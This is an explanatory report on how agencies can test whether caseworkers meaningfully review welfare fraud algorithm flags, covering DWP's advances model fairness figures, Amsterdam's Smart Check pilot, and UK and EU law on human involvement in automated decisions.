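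## How can an agency tell whether its caseworkers are using their judgement?

Random reviews let an agency learn about claims it would not otherwise check, but they don't correct mistakes made by the caseworkers doing the reviews. Most agencies have no better record of which claims were fraudulent than the list of claims their caseworkers refused. They therefore count the system's errors using the decisions of the same caseworkers they present as the safeguard against those errors. If the caseworkers are wrong, the system can look more accurate than it is.

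### Refusals as a yardstick

In the earlier example, if caseworkers refuse all 300 fraudulent flagged claims and one in ten of the honest ones, they make 770 refusals, and the recorded hit rate rises from 6% to 15.4%.

The effect on lift depends on whether caseworkers make the same mistakes with random control claims. If they know which claims are random and make no mistakes with them, the apparent lift is 7.7, meaning the system looks 7.7 times better than chance. Under blind review, they also wrongly refuse one in ten of the honest people in the random group, so they refuse 11.8% of random claims (the 2% that are fraudulent, plus a tenth of the other 98%) and the apparent lift is 1.3.

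| Caseworkers' mistakes | Flagged claims refused | Random claims refused | Apparent lift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 2% | 3 | 4 points |
| One in ten honest people refused, flagged claims only | 15.4% | 2% | 7.7 | 13.4 points |
| One in ten honest people refused in both groups | 15.4% | 11.8% | 1.3 | 3.6 points |

Blind review removes the difference in treatment but not the mistakes, and here it would lead the agency to undervalue a useful system. The gap between the two refusal rates is more reliable than their ratio, because wrongful refusals add nearly the same amount to both rates and mostly cancel out in the gap but not in the ratio. An agency that uses blind review should look at both the gap and the ratio.

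The mistakes do more damage when the agency retrains its model on caseworkers' past decisions, as the Department for Work and Pensions does with advances. In the example, 470 of the 770 "frauds" in the training data (61%) would be honest people.

Suppose the caseworkers' mistakes all involve untidy paperwork, which is unrelated to fraud. About 1,000 of the honest people flagged have untidy papers, and caseworkers refuse 47% of them. In the extreme case, the retrained model flags 5,000 claims for untidy papers alone. Of these, 100 are fraudulent, the same 2% as among all claims, but caseworkers also refuse 47% of the 4,900 honest people. The recorded hit rate rises from 15.4% to 48%, while the number of frauds found falls from 300 to 100. A real model would probably keep some of what it had learned about fraud, but the agency could not tell from its own figures that anything had gone wrong.

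### The UK advances model, group by group

The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) fairness assessment for 2024-25 gives two ratios for each group of claimants. The first compares how often the model referred the group's requests for an advance, and the second compares how often caseworkers refused those referred requests. DWP treats it as a good sign if the two ratios are "consistent", meaning both are above 1 or both are below 1.

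| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused once referred | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
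| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

Caseworkers were much less likely to refuse the older people whom the model referred so often, which is fairly good evidence that they don't just follow the model. If they refused every request it referred, or the same share from every group, every ratio in the fourth column would be about 1. Something in the requests, or about the people making them, affected the caseworkers' decisions.

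The ratio of 0.58 for older people may reflect caseworkers' leniency rather than claimants' honesty. If caseworkers believe that older people rarely commit fraud, they might look less hard and miss 42% of the frauds in that group, which would produce the same ratio. It is still more likely that the model overestimates older people's risk, because caseworkers would have to miss more than three-quarters of the fraud among people aged 66 and over for leniency alone to explain their ratio. But retraining the model on these decisions will correct it only if the caseworkers were right.

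The figure of 0.97 for non-UK nationals could also conceal mistakes by caseworkers. Suppose that 20% of flagged requests from UK nationals are fraudulent, but only 10% of those from non-UK nationals. If caseworkers make no mistakes with UK nationals but wrongly refuse about one in ten honest requests from non-UK nationals, perhaps because foreign documents are harder to check, they will refuse 19.4% of that group's flagged requests, compared with 20% for UK nationals. The ratio would again be 0.97, even though the model was half as accurate for non-UK nationals and caseworkers were harsher on them.

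Even if caseworkers are always right, non-UK nationals with genuine requests are delayed more often. When caseworkers refuse similar shares of the delayed requests from both groups, they also approve similar shares, so non-UK nationals are about 2.3 times as likely to have a request delayed and then approved.

### Is "consistency" a good test?

DWP's test checks only whether the two ratios fall on the same side of 1, so it can miss a large difference between them. DWP's own rule of thumb treats any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as too close to 1 to be notable. By that rule, the model refers couples about as often as single people, but caseworkers refuse the couples' requests only a quarter as often. Flags on couples are therefore much less reliable than flags on single people. DWP calls this a good outcome because both ratios are below 1.

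If a model estimated risk perfectly and flagged every request with more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent, whoever made it, a group with more risky requests would receive more flags. But flagged requests would be about equally likely to be fraudulent in every group, so the refusal ratio should be close to 1. By this standard, the result for non-UK nationals is the best in the table, although DWP classes it as inconsistent. DWP approves of the result for those aged 16 to 24, but it suggests that the model may flag too few of them, because their flags are correct more often than other people's.

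This standard can also mislead, because hit rates can differ between groups even when the model applies the same threshold to both. If all of one group's flagged requests carry a 12% risk, while half of another's carry 12% and half carry 40%, their hit rates will be 12% and 26%. A ratio far from 1 is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove unfairness. DWP describes its analysis as experimental and accepts that it may not be possible to make the two ratios match.

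People aged 66 and over make up only 0.1% of the data, because they can get Universal Credit only through a partner or by moving from tax credits, and DWP advises caution about their results. The exact figure of 49.24 is certainly unreliable, but both ratios are statistically significant, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model refers 1% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, it refers about half of those from the oldest group. The model probably had few past examples from this group to learn from, so their requests look unusual compared with its training data.

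That ratio also sets an upper limit on the share of requests the model flags, a figure DWP withholds. The model can't flag more than 100% of the oldest group's requests, so it flags at most about 2% of those from people aged 35 to 44 (100 ÷ 49.24). Since that is the largest age group, the other ratios imply that the model flags no more than about 4% of requests overall. If DWP's reported lift of 2.9 is right, the model on its own catches at most about 12% of fraudulent requests.

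DWP could not test for differences by race or any other protected characteristic except age, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered DWP's equality questions. It also examined each characteristic separately, so it cannot tell whether, say, the result for couples is partly due to their ages.

### Outside scrutiny

Campaigners had to press for these figures. Parliament's spending committee had concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, DWP responded by promising to publish an analysis of bias. Public Law Project then complained, in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, that DWP had not kept this promise in the accounts it published in July 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’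 reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier 11-page analysis, which the charity obtained through a freedom of information request. That analysis had also found statistically significant disparities, and DWP had concluded that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment.

A second criticism is that the model may not be worth using. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) calculated that caseworkers refuse about 2,300 of the model's referrals a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the advances DWP pays. DWP would not tell the magazine's sister publication whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project thinks the low savings raise questions about proportionality. She also objects that departments decide for themselves what to leave out of their public algorithm records, and that there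 is no way to complain about this as there is under freedom of information law. DWP withheld 17 fields from its record of this model.

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, goes further in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. It says the model scored around a million people in a year, calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias", and wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. The argument is strong for the older age groups, whose flags are wrong unusually often. It is weaker for people who report an illness, since the model referred them much less often than others in 2024-25. Nobody outside DWP can say how strong it is for nationality, because the evidence depends on whether caseworkers judged both groups equally well.

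Amnesty International's objection, which Trendall quotes, is probably the hardest to answer. Amnesty argues that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, and then used the lack of data as an excuse. DWP has a sound reason for not using the equality data, because people who decline to answer may differ from those who answer. But the lack of a result on race doesn't show that the systems are free of racial bias.

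The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK under the Brexit agreements, reached a more favourable conclusion and decided in August 2026 to take no further action. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown IMA staff, partly through classified information, that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The IMA was satisfied that European citizens covered by the agreements faced no greater risk of disadvantage.

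The first finding doesn't establish the second. The model referred non-UK nationals more often without using nationality, presumably because other details it used differ between the groups. The IMA may have seen separate results for European citizens, but DWP's published figures put all non-UK nationals together, so outsiders can't check the results for European citizens.

The published criticism and the IMA's decision both focus on the model. Neither includes a test of whether the caseworkers' refusals were right, although DWP uses those refusals to judge the model.

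### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested both its caseworkers and Smart Check, a machine-learning model meant to take over the first selection of welfare applications for investigation. Traditionally, a caseworker read each application and passed suspicious ones to the city's enforcement department, whose staff can demand bank statements and visit people at home.

Amsterdam's reviewers received far more information than DWP's do. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, describes a label for each application and a way of showing which data had led to it. One enforcement officer checked whether a labelled application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third official in a different department made the decision. The city gave them training and written instructions to discourage automation bias.

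Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The label on each case recorded whether officials thought it was worth investigating, rather than whether they had found fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, notes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that the city admitted these labels were open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally selected only about 7% of people.

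Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also worked out which applicants its caseworkers had wrongly selected under the old process, which agencies rarely do. It judged fairness by the share of each group that was wrongly selected, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

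| Who did the selecting | More often wrongly selected, by nationality | More often wrongly selected, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, past applications | Non-Dutch (by 30%) | Men (by 14%) |
| Adjusted model, past applications | Little difference | Men |
| Adjusted model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch | Women (by 22%) |

The first model would have passed DWP's consistency test. According to figures that Lighthouse Reports published, it flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, a ratio of 1.53. Of the people it flagged, 67% of the non-Dutch and 60% of the Dutch were flagged correctly, a ratio of 1.10. DWP would read this as a good outcome because both ratios are above 1. Amsterdam compared the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, and decided that the model was biased.

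To correct this, the city reweighted its training cases. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to those of people with a non-Western nationality and more to those of people with a Western one. It did the reverse for the other cases. This corrected the bias on past applications, but in the live pilot the bias returned in the opposite direction.

The result for sex reversed even though the city had made no adjustment for it, so overcorrection might explain the reversal for nationality but not the one for sex. The pilot's pattern matches the caseworkers' own. The enforcement officers may have been quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals. Each person they cleared counted as wrongly flagged, so the model would seem biased against the people the officers favoured. Chance or a different mix of applicants could also explain the pattern, and the published results don't show which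 explanation is right.

The city abandoned Smart Check in November 2023. Besides the new biases, the pilot had mostly led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and the chance that an investigation would find something had barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for a flag was too low, which the city could have fixed easily. A council representing benefit recipients had asked the city to stop in March 2022, arguing that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

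During the pilot the model replaced the caseworkers' selection entirely, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the city had left a random half of the applications to the caseworkers, it could have seen whether they too selected more Dutch people and women that summer.

The city was right to let outsiders test its model, though. Privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and gave them only the totals. DWP could let researchers test its model in the same way without publishing anything useful to fraudsters. The method requires some trust in the agency, especially as the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

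### Tests of the reviewers themselves

An agency's cheapest test is to compare its caseworkers' override rates, using records it already has. If each caseworker receives files at random, this comparison is more useful than the override rate for the whole office, which is hard to interpret. If 20 caseworkers share the 5,000 flagged claims, each will get 250, with about 15 frauds, give or take 7. If one refuses 16 claims and another refuses 80, the difference can't be due to the files. The agency still has to find out which caseworker is more accurate, and the comparison won't reveal a mistake that everyone makes.

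Appeals are also easy to count, but they can support very different conclusions. Suppose that 10% of the 470 people wrongly refused appeal and win, while 2% of the 300 fraudsters appeal and lose. The agency will hear 53 appeals. It can truthfully report that 94% of its 770 refusals stood, while a campaign group truthfully reports that 89% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure shows that 61% of the refusals were wrong. Appeals also never reveal fraudulent claims that a caseworker approved.

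Appeals may be especially uninformative for advances, because someone who is refused can ask again or wait for the first ordinary payment. According to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), appeals against these decisions follow the standard route, with no separate process for cases the model refers. DWP would therefore have to link appeals to the model's referrals before it could learn anything from them. The reasons people give for appealing are still worth reading, since ten successful appeals about the same type of misread document point to a fixable problem.

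Planted cases, which are test files with known answers, measure mistakes more directly. The agency adds them to the normal queue, including some honest claims with a high score and some fraudulent ones with no flag. If caseworkers refuse 10 of 100 honest test files, their true rate of wrongful refusals is probably between 4% and 16%. That is precise enough to assess a team but not an individual. A caseworker who wrongly refuses one honest claim in ten has a 12% chance of making no mistakes on 20 honest test files.

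The main difficulty with planted test files is making them realistic. Caseworkers can't ring an invented claimant's landlord, so the test measures how they read documents, not whether they look for more evidence. The files can also include only the kinds of fraud their writer has thought of. Staff who recognise a test file will take extra care with it, which makes the whole team look better than it is. An agency should tell staff that it plants test files, but not which ones they are, and should avoid using the results to punish anyone.

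An agency can test real decisions by having a second caseworker decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing the flag or the first decision. Agreement between the two doesn't prove that either is right. If both wrongly refuse one honest person in ten, but for unrelated reasons, the second will also refuse about 347 of the 770 people the first refused (all 300 frauds and 47 of the 470 honest people). If both distrust untidy paperwork in the same way, the second will refuse all 770, and the agency will wrongly conclude that its caseworkers are judging claims well.

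The second reviewer therefore needs to gather more evidence, for instance by ringing the landlord, rather than just reread the file. Checking 200 refusals this way would take one person about ten months at one a day, and would show that between 54% and 68% of them were wrong. The agency should check some approvals too, or it will learn only about caseworkers who are too strict. Because these are real claims, unlike planted cases, the agency can also give people their money back when it finds a mistake.

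With good estimates of both kinds of mistake, the agency can correct its figures:

True fraud rate = (share refused − share of honest claims refused) ÷ (share of frauds refused − share of honest claims refused)

In the example, caseworkers refuse every fraudulent claim and 10% of honest ones. The fraud rate is (15.4% − 10%) ÷ 90%, or 6%, among flagged claims and (11.8% − 10%) ÷ 90%, or 2%, among random claims, so the corrected lift is 3, the true value. But when fraud is rare, a small error in the assumed refusal rate for honest claims can change the result a lot. If the agency thought that caseworkers refused 11% of honest claims instead of 10%, it would calculate a lift of 5.5. It would do better to have a second reviewer check the refusals among its random control claims.

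None of these tests shows whether the flag itself influences caseworkers. To find out, the agency can show the flag on a random half of flagged claims and hide it on the rest, much as the Colorado child protection trial did with its risk score. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of honest people when they can't see the flag and 10% when they can. They would then refuse 10.7% of claims overall without the flag and 15.4% with it, and the agency would need about 800 files in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It already reviews 5,000 claims, well above the roughly 1,600 this test needs.

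A higher refusal rate could also mean that the flag helped caseworkers find more fraud, so a second reviewer should check a sample of the refusals from each half. An agency that normally shows its flags can hide some of them without much risk to honest claimants. But DWP hides the score to protect people from biased decisions, so it would have to show caseworkers some scores and expose those claimants to that risk. It could instead run the test on copies of old requests, as Amsterdam did before its pilot, though its staff could not then ask the claimants questions.

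## What does the law count as meaningful human involvement?

Meaningful human involvement under data protection law depends mostly on whether a person really made the decision. Testing caseworkers measures something broader, how good their decisions are. A caseworker who studies the file and is free to pay the claim probably meets the legal requirement, even if the agency hides the risk score from them. Software that stops a payment before anyone has looked at the claim is harder to defend.

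### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered credit scoring by the German agency SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

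The court held that the score could itself be the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score played a "determining role". If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

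The judgment depends heavily on those facts. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders drew on the scores. The facts at a benefits agency may be quite different. In the earlier example, careful caseworkers clear 94% of flags, so a flag hardly determines the outcome. A flag would determine the outcome if caseworkers refused all 5,000 flagged claims.

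A high refusal rate doesn't prove that caseworkers rely on the flag, though, because the flags may be right. The agency would get better evidence from the test described earlier, in which it hides the flag on a random half of the claims. Blind review gives the agency an even stronger defence, because caseworkers can't draw strongly on a score they haven't seen. They may still draw on the fact that the claim is in the fraud queue.

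### A payment that stops before anyone looks

Suppose the woman with the cleaning job asks for an advance. Software gives her a score of 87 and stops the payment, and a caseworker opens her file the next day. The court's three conditions for Article 22 apply to the pause as follows:

1. There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include a measure that affects someone, so stopping money that she would otherwise have received probably qualifies, even if the stop is temporary.
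2. Automated processing alone must produce it. Nobody considered her case before the payment stopped. The caseworker will decide something else, namely whether to release the money.
3. It must affect her significantly. One day's delay may not matter to somebody with savings, but it does to somebody who can't buy food. A suspension lasting weeks, like many in HMRC's Child Benefit exercise, would very probably meet this condition.

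The agency could reply that the pause only prepares for a human decision. The court rejected a similar argument about SCHUFA's score, but partly because two separate organisations were involved and the applicant could have been left without an explanation from either. A benefits agency makes both the score and the final decision, so a claimant knows whom to ask. The agency's argument is therefore stronger than SCHUFA's, but the pause may still cause a claimant to miss her rent before a person decides her case.

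If the pause meets all three conditions, Article 22 prohibits it whether or not the claimant complains, unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions authorised by law. An agency would normally need the last of these. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a country may authorise, but does not itself authorise it. The court held that the authorising law must include safeguards, including sound statistical methods, steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and the claimant's rights to have a person intervene, to give her side and to challenge the decision.

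The sums at stake can be large. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

### The UK rules since February 2026

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether there was meaningful involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person from their data.

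The law no longer generally bans automating significant decisions. An organisation may now automate most of them if it tells people about the decisions and lets them respond, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records, which matter for disability benefits. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, Public Law Project objected that the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where sensitive data were involved.

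Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to exclude nominal checks or to accept them as meaningful.

The Act's ordinary rules cover favourable decisions as well as adverse ones, unlike its separate rules for criminal law enforcement, which cover only adverse decisions. DWP's automatic approval of some advances may therefore be a solely automated significant decision. Few claimants will object to an approval, but they have some interest in knowing how DWP decided because an advance is a debt.

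The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out what it expects of the human in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making.) The person should:

- review the decision at a point when they can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence it;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
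- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision before it takes effect. Checking a sample is not enough, because the remaining decisions get no human review. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did.

This is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice* reported in August that the ICO expected to finish the guidance that summer. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely before 2027.

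### When a click is not a decision

The ICO's clearest examples of failed human review come from recruitment. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers it looked at thought their software only supported decisions, because a manager chose who went through to the next stage. In one case study, the software marked each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the green candidates and barely glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

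The same office can therefore make human decisions about some people and automated decisions about others. Even one caseworker can do both, by spending an hour on a claim with a score of 70 and refusing one with a score of 87 at a glance. An agency can't satisfy the ICO's test just by pointing to its written procedure.

HMRC told auditors that its staff had made every Child Benefit suspension manually. If staff had instructions to suspend payment for every travel match, they had no discretion, and their involvement was only a token gesture by the ICO's standard. The 2025 suspensions predate the new definition, but the ICO regards the new wording as clarifying a standard it already applied.

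HMRC might instead argue that its system only applies a simple rule set by a person. The ICO's draft excludes such systems, giving the example of a shop's list of the payment cards it accepts, but the ICO also says in *What is ADM?* that a system doesn't have to be complex to be covered. A rule that flags savings above a legal limit seems similar to the card list, while treating a missing return flight as evidence of emigration seems closer to evaluating the person. The draft leaves cases between these two open to argument.

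Claimants can also rely on the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. Counsel suggests that a fully automated process with little oversight might breach that requirement. Whether or not a human took part, claimants could also argue that a decision was discriminatory or rested on an irrational consideration.

### The new UK fraud Act

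The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025*, passed on 2 December 2025, gives DWP a new source of flags. Banks must look for accounts that receive benefits but whose holders seem not to meet the eligibility rules, such as a Universal Credit claimant's account with more than £16,000 in it. The *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations* brought these powers into force two months after the Act was passed.

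MPs examining the bill heard that each flag would go to a human investigator and that a person would be involved in decisions under all five of its main DWP measures, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill (Second sitting)*. Human review makes sense because some compensation payments don't count towards the savings limit, and a bank balance won't show where the money came from.

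Campaigners wanted the promise written into the Act itself. Big Brother Watch's *Briefing on the Public Authorities Fraud Error and Recovery Bill* (2025) supported an amendment by Lord Vaux under which a flag would not be grounds for suspicion and a suitably senior and experienced person would have to review it. In *Consideration of Lords Amendments* (2025), Big Brother Watch and the legal charity JUSTICE backed a Lords amendment that required a human to be involved in any decision to change a benefit or begin an intrusive investigation.

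A claimant can legally rely on an assurance to MPs or a proposed amendment only if the final Act contains the duty it describes. That duty would be in Schedule 3, which contains the verification rules. Its wording also matters, because somebody who approves 200 flags an hour could satisfy a requirement that "a human" be involved. Lord Vaux's proposal was more demanding, and it also addressed confirmation bias by having the reviewer told how little a flag proves.

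### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. These include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A fraud model that only chooses claims for checking seems likely to be covered too, although an agency might argue that it is exempt because the Act's list doesn't mention such models. The check is about eligibility, and the Act's exception for minor or preparatory tasks doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Simple data matching under rules written by officials would mostly fall outside the Act.

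Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

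The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but gave systems already in use by public authorities until August 2030 in most cases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main date to as late as December 2027, so agencies should check the current official text for the deadline. The Act covers Dutch agencies such as UWV but not DWP.

### Does blind review pass?

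No court or regulator seems to have ruled on a caseworker who doesn't know that a model was involved. The ICO's draft conditions give different results for the caseworker's refusal and for the automatic pause before it.

| ICO condition | Refusal after blind review | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews it before it takes effect | Met | Not met |
| The person can change the outcome | Met, if they are free to pay | Only after the pause has begun |
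| The person understands the system | Not met, if they don't know it exists | Nobody is involved |
| The person considers the relevant data | Met, unless the agency hides an outside record | Nobody is involved |

Taken literally, the third condition is a problem for DWP, because its caseworkers don't know that a model made the referral. But the ICO wrote its conditions for people who check a system's answer. A caseworker who never sees that answer can't rubber-stamp it and must decide from the evidence, as officials did before risk scores existed. Showing the caseworker a score of 87 would create pressure, so it would be odd if doing so made the refusal more human in law. A court might still worry that profiling determined who faced the risk of refusal, and the 2025 Act requires it to consider profiling.

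UWV's version of blind review avoids most of the difficulty because its staff know that a scan exists. An agency can teach such staff how the model works and how it goes wrong without revealing anything about a particular file, and DWP could do the same.

The AI Act is stricter. A caseworker who has never heard of the model can't interpret its output, decide to disregard that output or watch for automation bias, so they can't provide the oversight described in Article 14. But the Act doesn't require the overseer to be the caseworker. An agency could assign oversight to a monitoring team that sees the scores, the reasons and the pattern of flags across groups, while caseworkers decide the claims blind.

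This arrangement seems lawful if the monitoring team has the power to release a payment or switch the model off, and caseworkers still decide every claim properly. A team that only writes quarterly reports can't override anything. Under the ICO's draft, monitoring overall results can't make up for individual decisions that nobody considered.

It also fits the ICO's distinction between "involvement", which comes before a decision, and "intervention", which a person can request after an automated one. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO expects whoever handles such a request to have all the data the system used. The first caseworker could therefore review the claim blind, and a colleague who has all the data could handle any challenge.

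None of this fixes the problem with the automatic pause. The agency could keep paying until somebody has reviewed the case, as HMRC now does, or have a person approve each pause before it starts. Otherwise it may have to treat the pause as an automated decision and provide the safeguards. These would do little for somebody waiting for an advance, because the ICO normally allows up to a month to answer a challenge, far longer than the typical delay when DWP approves an advance.

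### Who must be told what

Under both the ICO's draft and the AI Act, the people who oversee a system should understand how it works and how it can fail, but neither clearly entitles a caseworker to see each file's score or the reasons it was flagged.

Claimants are entitled to more information if the decision was solely automated. The ICO's draft requires an explanation of the particular decision, which should cover the contributing factors, any profiling, and any influence from another organisation's data. A copy of the agency's privacy notice is not enough. The woman with the cleaning job would learn that software had paused her advance partly because of her new bank account, and how to object. EU law similarly entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

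If a caseworker really made the decision, the UK safeguards for automated decisions don't apply. The claimant can still appeal, and *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that other laws may still require transparency and human review. But she may never learn that a model flagged her claim. The AI Act partly fills this gap for people in the EU. Under Article 86, someone adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask what part the system played, even if an official made the decision. An agency that uses blind review might answer that it based the refusal on the file, not the output, although the claimant would not have faced the review without that output.

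Telling claimants can also unblind the caseworker, because a claimant who has just read that software flagged her bank account will probably mention it when the caseworker calls. The agency could have a different team send the explanation and answer questions about it, or ask the caseworker to record a provisional view before calling.

The public needs different information, including what the system is for, how accurate it is and whom it flags most. An agency can publish this without revealing its thresholds.

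### Can a human check make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 of these policies and argued that they make matters worse because people can't reliably provide the oversight expected. In Green's view, the presence of a human gives false reassurance, which helps agencies adopt faulty tools and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid blame. Green would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could use the tool.

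UK law gives agencies the kind of incentive Green describes. An agency that admits to automating a decision has to explain it and offer a human review, while one that adds a caseworker can say that these duties don't apply. Token involvement shouldn't exempt the agency, but somebody has to prove that it was token. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

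The child protection results from Allegheny County and Colorado suggest that people can sometimes oversee algorithms. But the staff there had time, information and experience, so their success doesn't show that merely requiring a human is enough.

Another reply is that catching errors is only part of a reviewer's job. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes other roles, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity and slowing a process down. A caseworker who rings the claimant may be worth having even if they correct few flags. But an agency that keeps caseworkers for these other roles shouldn't present them as protection against the model's mistakes.

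Green's proposal is demanding but not impossible. Amsterdam did much of what Green proposes with Smart Check, but it ran the pilot despite the objections of the benefit recipients' council. Consultation alone therefore doesn't amount to the public approval that Green wants.

In the UK, the public often lacks the information to judge whether human involvement is meaningful. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026) summarises the Public Accounts Committee's *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud* (2026). Government bodies had published 125 records of their algorithms, up from 33 at the time of the committee's report on AI a year earlier, and officials knew that some were missing. Only 11 of the records mentioned fraud. The committee wants all public bodies to publish these records, with as much detail as possible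 without helping fraudsters.

The same committee also thinks the law may restrict fraud detection too much. It reported that the law doesn't allow individual profiling, so the government can't treat somebody's known fraud as a sign of future fraud. This can't be true of all fraud detection, since DWP already scores individual requests for advances. The committee's example is the Local Audit and Accountability Act 2014, which doesn't allow profiling of individuals' behaviour. It asked the government's fraud authority to tell Parliament where changes would help. Allowing past fraud as a flag might well raise the hit rate, but it would also be one of the reasons most likely to make a caseworker read an ambiguous tenancy agreement as a sham.
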